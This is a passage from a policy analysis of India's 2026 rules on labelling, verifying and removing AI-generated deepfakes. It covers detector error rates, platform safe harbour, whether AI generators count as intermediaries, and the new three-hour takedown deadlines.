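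IAMAI is partly right about interoperability. The rules name no standard, so every tool could comply with its own system and leave platforms unable to read most of them. An open standard like C2PA is meant to prevent this, but it works only if companies adopt it and keep its records intact. IAMAI's members partly control whether that happens, so the problem is a better argument for agreeing on a standard than for having no label. WITNESS also wanted interoperability, but it called on India to develop transparency regulations that provide it.

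The privacy objection depends on details that the rules leave open. The rules require an identifier for the tool, not the user. But if a company gives each file its own identifier and logs which account made it, the file can be traced to a person. That would help a victim find who made a fake, but it could also expose an anonymous critic of a politician. A company can reduce the risk by using one identifier for the whole tool, if the ministry accepts that as "unique".

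IT for Change (2025), an Indian digital-rights group, argued in its submission that labels and user declarations are inadequate for dealing with synthetic content that goes viral. Even if a label worked perfectly, viewers could still share the content and might remember what it showed. IAMAI used the weaknesses of labelling to argue for doing less, but IT for Change's objection implies that a government worried about viral fakes has to do more than require labels.

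In April 2026, two months after the rules took effect, the ministry wanted stricter labelling rules because of "unsatisfactory compliance", according to Vision IAS's *Govt to tighten AI labelling rules for social media over ‘unsatisfactory compliance’* (2026). This judgement doesn't show how often platforms labelled content or why they fell short. They may have lacked the technology, as IAMAI had predicted, or they may have had it and shown the labels too briefly.

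### The April 2026 proposal for continuous labels

MeitY's proposal of 21 April addressed only brief or inconspicuous labels. It would replace "prominent visibility" with "continuous and clearly visible display" of the label "throughout the duration of the content" (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). ThePrint explains that a notice in the opening seconds of a video would no longer be enough. The industry had 16 days to comment on the proposal.

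The change makes sense because people scroll into videos halfway through, and anyone can cut off the first five seconds before reposting. A label embedded in the picture throughout would remain in any clip from the video, but one overlaid by the platform's player may disappear when someone downloads the file. The proposal does not specify which method to use. It also leaves the audio rule unchanged, so a cloned voice would still need a disclosure only at the start, where it is easiest to remove.

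IAMAI had warned in November that labels "may impose significant burdens without commensurate benefits", and continuous labels make this concern more serious for small firms and creative work. A large platform can add an overlay to its player once and use it everywhere, but a small editing app with no player would have to write the label into every exported frame. The phrase "the content" creates a problem for film-makers. If a ten-minute short has one synthetic crowd scene, it is unclear whether the label must stay up for that scene or for the whole film, and none of the exclusions mentions fiction. MeitY could fix much of this by tying the label to the synthetic part and saying who has to add it. It could still require continuous labels on content less deceptive than the fake confession, such as realistic but invented news scenes that carry a disclosure.

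The proposal still appeared to be a draft in early August 2026, which left the February standard of a "prominent" label in force. An official statement on 6 August listed clear labels and traceable metadata among India's deepfake measures, according to IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026).

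## Checking users' declarations, removing content and platform liability

People who make deepfakes to deceive others are unlikely to label them. MeitY addressed this with rule 4(1A), which requires the largest platforms to ask users whether a post is synthetic and then to check their answers. IAMAI called this duty neither technically feasible nor legally sound, and Sharma reported that it was the one that most worried the large social media companies.

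### Rule 4(1A) step by step

Suppose someone uploads the fake confession to a platform large enough for the rule to apply. Under the October draft from MeitY, the platform would have had to do the following before the video went live:

1. Ask the user to declare whether the video is synthetic.
2. Use technical measures to check the answer, taking into account the video's "nature, format, and source".
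3. Show a clear label if the declaration or the check confirms that the video is synthetic.

A platform that "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" synthetic content that broke the rules would count as having failed to exercise due diligence, which puts its safe harbour at risk.

The final rule has the same steps as the draft, according to SCC Online (2026). The draft required "reasonable and appropriate" technical measures, and the final clause, which WITNESS quotes, requires "appropriate" ones. Dropping "reasonable" probably changes little, because an explanation attached to the rule still refers to "reasonable and proportionate" measures. The narrower definition of SGI matters more because it leaves out text, so platforms don't have to check written posts. CCIA's *India’s 2026 AI- and Content-Related Amendments to IT Rules* (2026) gives AI-generated text as an example of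 content that nobody can reliably identify. This is a fair point about the draft, but the labelling duty that became law doesn't cover text.

The explanation is ambiguous about how much a platform must achieve. It refers to reasonable measures to verify declarations "and to ensure" that no synthetic content is published without a declaration or label. If "reasonable measures" applies to both duties, a platform that took such measures has complied even when an unlabelled fake gets through. If the duty to ensure is separate, every unlabelled fake is a breach. Nishith Desai Associates (2026) read it the first way, while SCC Online's summary lists the two as separate responsibilities. The first reading fits the rule as a whole better, because singling out platforms that "knowingly" let violations pass would serve little purpose if every miss were already a breach.

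SFLC.in worried that "failed to act upon" could be read separately from "knowingly", so that mere inaction would cost a platform its immunity and push it to monitor everything. IGAP, an Indian policy organisation, made a similar argument about the draft, according to Storyboard18's *IGAP flags overreach in MeitY’s draft deepfake regulations, warns of pre-emptive censorship*. Nishith Desai Associates point out that the final rules still set no threshold for knowledge and do not specify whether an innocent failure to detect a fake endangers safe harbour. If a detector gives the confession video a 60% chance of being synthetic and the platform publishes it without a label, it is unclear whether the platform "knew".

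### Whether platforms can verify declarations

A platform can check a declaration by reading the data embedded in the file or by running a detector that looks for traces of manipulation in the picture or sound. The embedded data is often missing by the time a file reaches the platform, so the platform has to rely mostly on the detector.

WITNESS runs a rapid response force that examines suspected deepfakes and has built a benchmark for detectors called TRIED. It reports that detectors give inconsistent results across file types, media and contexts, with significant numbers of false positives and false negatives. AMCHAM India (2026), the American Chamber of Commerce in India, says that no current system is accurate enough to act on without many false positives. AMCHAM India's members have an interest in saying so, but WITNESS does not run a platform. Neither gives an error rate, so their accounts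 support IAMAI's claim that detectors are unreliable but don't show how unreliable they are.

Even a good detector runs into trouble at this scale, because most uploads are genuine. Take a platform with 10 million uploads a day, of which 5%, or 500,000, are synthetic. A detector that is right 95% of the time on each kind would correctly flag 475,000 synthetic posts. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the 9.5 million genuine ones, which is another 475,000, so half of all its flags would be wrong. These numbers are invented, but the effect is real, and the platform can change it only by improving the detector or by choosing which mistakes to make:

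| Detector | Correct flags | False flags | Synthetic posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time on each kind | 475,000 | 475,000 | 25,000 |
| Right 99% of the time on each kind | 495,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Cautious: catches 60% of synthetic posts, wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine ones | 300,000 | 9,500 | 200,000 |

Human reviewers could not easily correct the first detector's errors. At one minute per post, checking its 950,000 daily flags would take about 2,000 people working a full eight-hour shift every day.

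If users honestly declare 400,000 of the synthetic posts, the platform can label those straight away, but the remaining work becomes harder. The 95% detector then searches the other 9.6 million posts for 100,000 undeclared synthetic posts. It finds 95,000 of them but also flags 475,000 genuine posts, so five out of six flags are wrong.

The ministry can reasonably reply that the rule requires appropriate measures, not perfect detection. A platform can check every upload, and the cautious detector in the table would mislabel few genuine posts. IAMAI was right that nobody can verify every declaration accurately, but that doesn't mean platforms can't comply.

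Whether that reply is good enough depends on what "appropriate" means, and the rules give no figure. The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body for data protection, warned about this uncertainty in its comments on the draft. Officials have since said that companies must be ready to demonstrate the reliability of their tools, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Grants Social Media Platforms Time to Integrate AI-Labelling Tech* (2026). Over-labelling is safer for a company because nobody penalises it for labelling too much, whereas if it chose the cautious setting it would have to defend 200,000 unlabelled fakes a day.

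A false label is less drastic than removal, but it can still do damage. If a detector marks a genuine video of police beating a protester as synthetic, the police can cite the label to deny the beating. WITNESS objects that the rules give users no way to challenge such a mistake. The user can probably still complain through the platform's ordinary grievance system, but the platform has seven days to respond, and the video may no longer be news by then.

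### What the final rules prohibit

The October draft was mainly about disclosure. The final rules also list kinds of synthetic content that services must try to block altogether, whether or not they carry a label:

- child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, and obscene or sexually explicit content
- false documents and false electronic records
- content about making or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition
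- deceptive depictions of a real person or event

The duty falls on any intermediary that helps people create or share synthetic content, so it reaches well beyond the largest platforms. The list of prohibited content isn't exhaustive either, as WITNESS notes that services must deploy measures against synthetic content that violates "any law for the time being in force". A classifier can recognise known abuse images fairly well by comparing them with a database, but it is hard to see how one could recognise defamation, which can depend on whether, for example, a shopkeeper accused of fraud really committed it.

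The new rules also provide for disclosing an offending user's identity to a victim, or to someone acting for the victim, where the law allows it. This could solve the shopkeeper's problem of not knowing whom to sue. WITNESS objects that the user gets no advance notice and that no court has to approve the disclosure, so a politician who claimed to be a victim could try to unmask an anonymous critic. The requirement that the law allow the disclosure offers some protection, but platforms will have to work out how much.

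### Proactive checking and "actual knowledge"

IAMAI's phrase "legally sound" is probably based on *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, which lets platforms wait for a court order or government notice before removing content. DSCI explicitly argued that verifying declarations and stopping unlabelled posts before publication risks amounting to pre-screening, which may conflict with the judgment. *Rethinking India's Draft Rules For Synthetically Generated Content* (Anand, Bhatnagar and Puranik, 2025) also considers the draft's duties constitutionally problematic.

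This objection to the draft was arguable but far from conclusive. Section 79 lists due diligence and actual knowledge as separate conditions, and the government can argue that checking declarations belongs to the first, while the judgment interpreted the second. Proactive checking was not entirely new either. A law professor points out in *From draft to notification* (The Week, 2026) that the 2021 rules already gave the largest platforms a limited duty to look for certain kinds of unlawful content. Checking whether a video is synthetic is also different from deciding whether it is unlawful, since most synthetic videos break no law.

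The February prohibitions made the objection much stronger. A service that must stop synthetic content that violates any law has to judge whether content is legal before anyone complains, whereas *Shreya Singhal* let platforms leave that judgment to courts and officials. The rules soften this by requiring only reasonable and appropriate technical measures. But the professor in The Week argues that liability, which used to depend on what a platform knew about a particular post, may now depend on how good its tools are.

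According to Bar and Bench (2026), platforms that remove or disable access to synthetic content in compliance with the rules do not violate the safe-harbour conditions in section 79(2).

The protection covers removal and blocking but doesn't mention labels that a platform wrongly attaches to genuine videos. A court would be reluctant, however, to punish a company for applying a label that the rules required. The Week also raises doubts about voluntary moderation that goes further than the rules require. A more basic weakness is that the clause is only a ministry's rule, so a judge who read section 79(2) differently would have to follow the section.

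### Whether AI generators are intermediaries

All of this assumes that the company has a safe harbour to lose. SFLC.in argues that services such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Claude are not intermediaries, partly because the IT Act separately defines an "originator" as someone who generates or sends a message, or causes one to be generated or sent. The definition excludes intermediaries, so SFLC.in concludes that a company can't be an intermediary for content it generates.

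The Act supports a counterargument, because it defines an intermediary broadly, to include anyone who provides "any service with respect to that record". A user who types a prompt also arguably causes the resulting image to exist, and so is its originator. The government said in July 2026 that the answer depends on the service. This is reasonable as law, since one company may both generate and host pictures, but it gives developers little help in deciding which rules to follow.

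SFLC.in's argument is stronger on immunity than on the definition. The safe-harbour route open to most platforms requires that a company not "select or modify" the information it transmits. A service that generates an entire image can hardly meet that condition, even if the law calls it an intermediary. It could still be liable under other laws for what it produced.

The threat of losing safe harbour works better where a generator belongs to a social network. In January 2026, before the new rules, the government sent X a formal notice about sexualised images of women and minors linked to Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, and warned that X's immunity was at risk. X then blocked about 3,500 pieces of content and deleted more than 600 accounts, according to ThePrint's *3 hrs to take down content* (2026). X needed the immunity to cover a great deal of other users' content, unlike a company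 that offers only an image generator.

### Three hours to remove content

The change that caused most alarm in the industry after February had little to do with declarations. The final rules cut the time platforms have to respond to orders and complaints:

| Trigger | Before | Since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court order or government notice to remove content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Individual's complaint about intimate or artificially morphed images of themselves | 24 hours | 2 hours |
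| Most other complaints seeking removal of prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| General complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

The October draft that IAMAI commented on contained none of these limits. The shorter limits were already in force when some press reports in August 2026 described them as proposals. PPC Land (2026) confirms that the three-hour limit took effect on 20 February.

The new deadlines apply to every kind of content, as CCIA stresses. AMCHAM India's paper mistakenly lists 36 hours for government orders about non-synthetic material. The amendment replaced that limit for all content, so an order against a newspaper cartoon now has the same deadline as one against the fake confession.

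The shopkeeper may not need an order. When someone complains about a morphed image of themselves, the platform has two hours to act, less time than it gets for a court order, and it has to decide for itself whether the image is morphed. That is hard to decide in two hours if the person complaining is a minister and the video might be genuine.

Abhishek Singh, a senior MeitY official, defended the three-hour limit to ThePrint, saying that if a platform removes such content after 36 hours, "the damage is done". This is the best argument for the change, and it's hard to rebut for sexual images. Singh added that platforms could act instantly, since they already remove copyrighted cricket clips without waiting for a complaint. That comparison is weaker, because copyright systems match uploads against a reference copy that the owner has supplied, and a new deepfake has none. Copyright-style matching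 would help against re-uploads of a fake that the platform had already identified.

Platforms don't need to detect the content, though, when an order gives the link. ThePrint quotes an unnamed industry expert who called three hours "doable" because platforms already meet similar deadlines during elections, when they get the email, click the link and take the post down. The Broadband India Forum (BIF), whose patron members include Meta and Google, replied that two or three hours "may not be feasible" given the internal checks and approvals. Both may be right, since deleting a post takes seconds and platforms spend the rest of the time deciding whether the order is valid and covers the right content. Under the shorter limit, platforms will check less and comply more, which will hurt users with lawful posts.

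Each additional authority that sends such notices to intermediaries adds to the work that platforms must finish within three hours. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) issued a notification in May about sending them, and the Delhi Home Department (2026) issued one in June.

One idea, called "stop the clock", is for a platform to restrict the content temporarily while it reviews the order and gives the authorities time to respond. This would protect a victim almost as quickly as deletion and let the platform restore a lawful post. It would help journalists less, because even a temporary restriction could keep a report offline when it was most relevant.

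### How industry bodies reacted

ThePrint reported in February that IAMAI, NASSCOM and BIF were preparing submissions on the final rules, and that their main concerns were the three-hour window and the short notice. If IAMAI filed a submission, it is not public.

In its comments on the draft, DSCI accepted stronger duties, including "auditable detection accuracy", for high-risk content such as realistic impersonation and financial fraud, and asked for lighter duties for other content. This was more useful than IAMAI's call for technology-neutral rules, because it gave the ministry a way to act on deepfakes without making platforms verify every ordinary video. CCIA asked the government to pause the final rules and reopen consultation, and warned of trade concerns because the burden falls heavily on American companies.

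AMCHAM India, which also speaks for American companies, called the amendments "commendable" and a "landmark step", but it asked for longer, tiered time limits, minimum detection standards and a clear safe harbour for companies that comply in good faith. It also asked what platforms should do about synthetic content posted before the rules began. Its paper cites Business Standard's coverage of the "unimplementable" complaint as the source for its table of problems. The praise seems mostly a matter of tone, since the rules were already law and an association that wanted guidance from the ministry had good reason to be polite.

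### Enforcement

The ministry has sent mixed signals about how strictly it will apply the rules. MediaNama (2026) reports that Krishnan told companies at a closed meeting on 25 February that there would be no extensions or exemptions. Outlook Business, citing The Economic Times, later reported that the government would give platforms time to integrate labelling technology before enforcing the rules strictly. Perhaps the ministry refused to change the date but then chose not to enforce the labelling duties strictly at first. MediaNama filed a freedom-of-information request asking whether MeitY had consulted anyone, including the law ministry, about the three-hour limit.

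MeitY's informal leniency does not bind the courts, so it protects platforms less than it seems to. If the shopkeeper sued over an unlabelled fake video posted in March 2026, the platform could tell the judge that officials had promised time to adapt, but the judge would still have to consider whether the platform had met its due diligence duties on the day the video went up.
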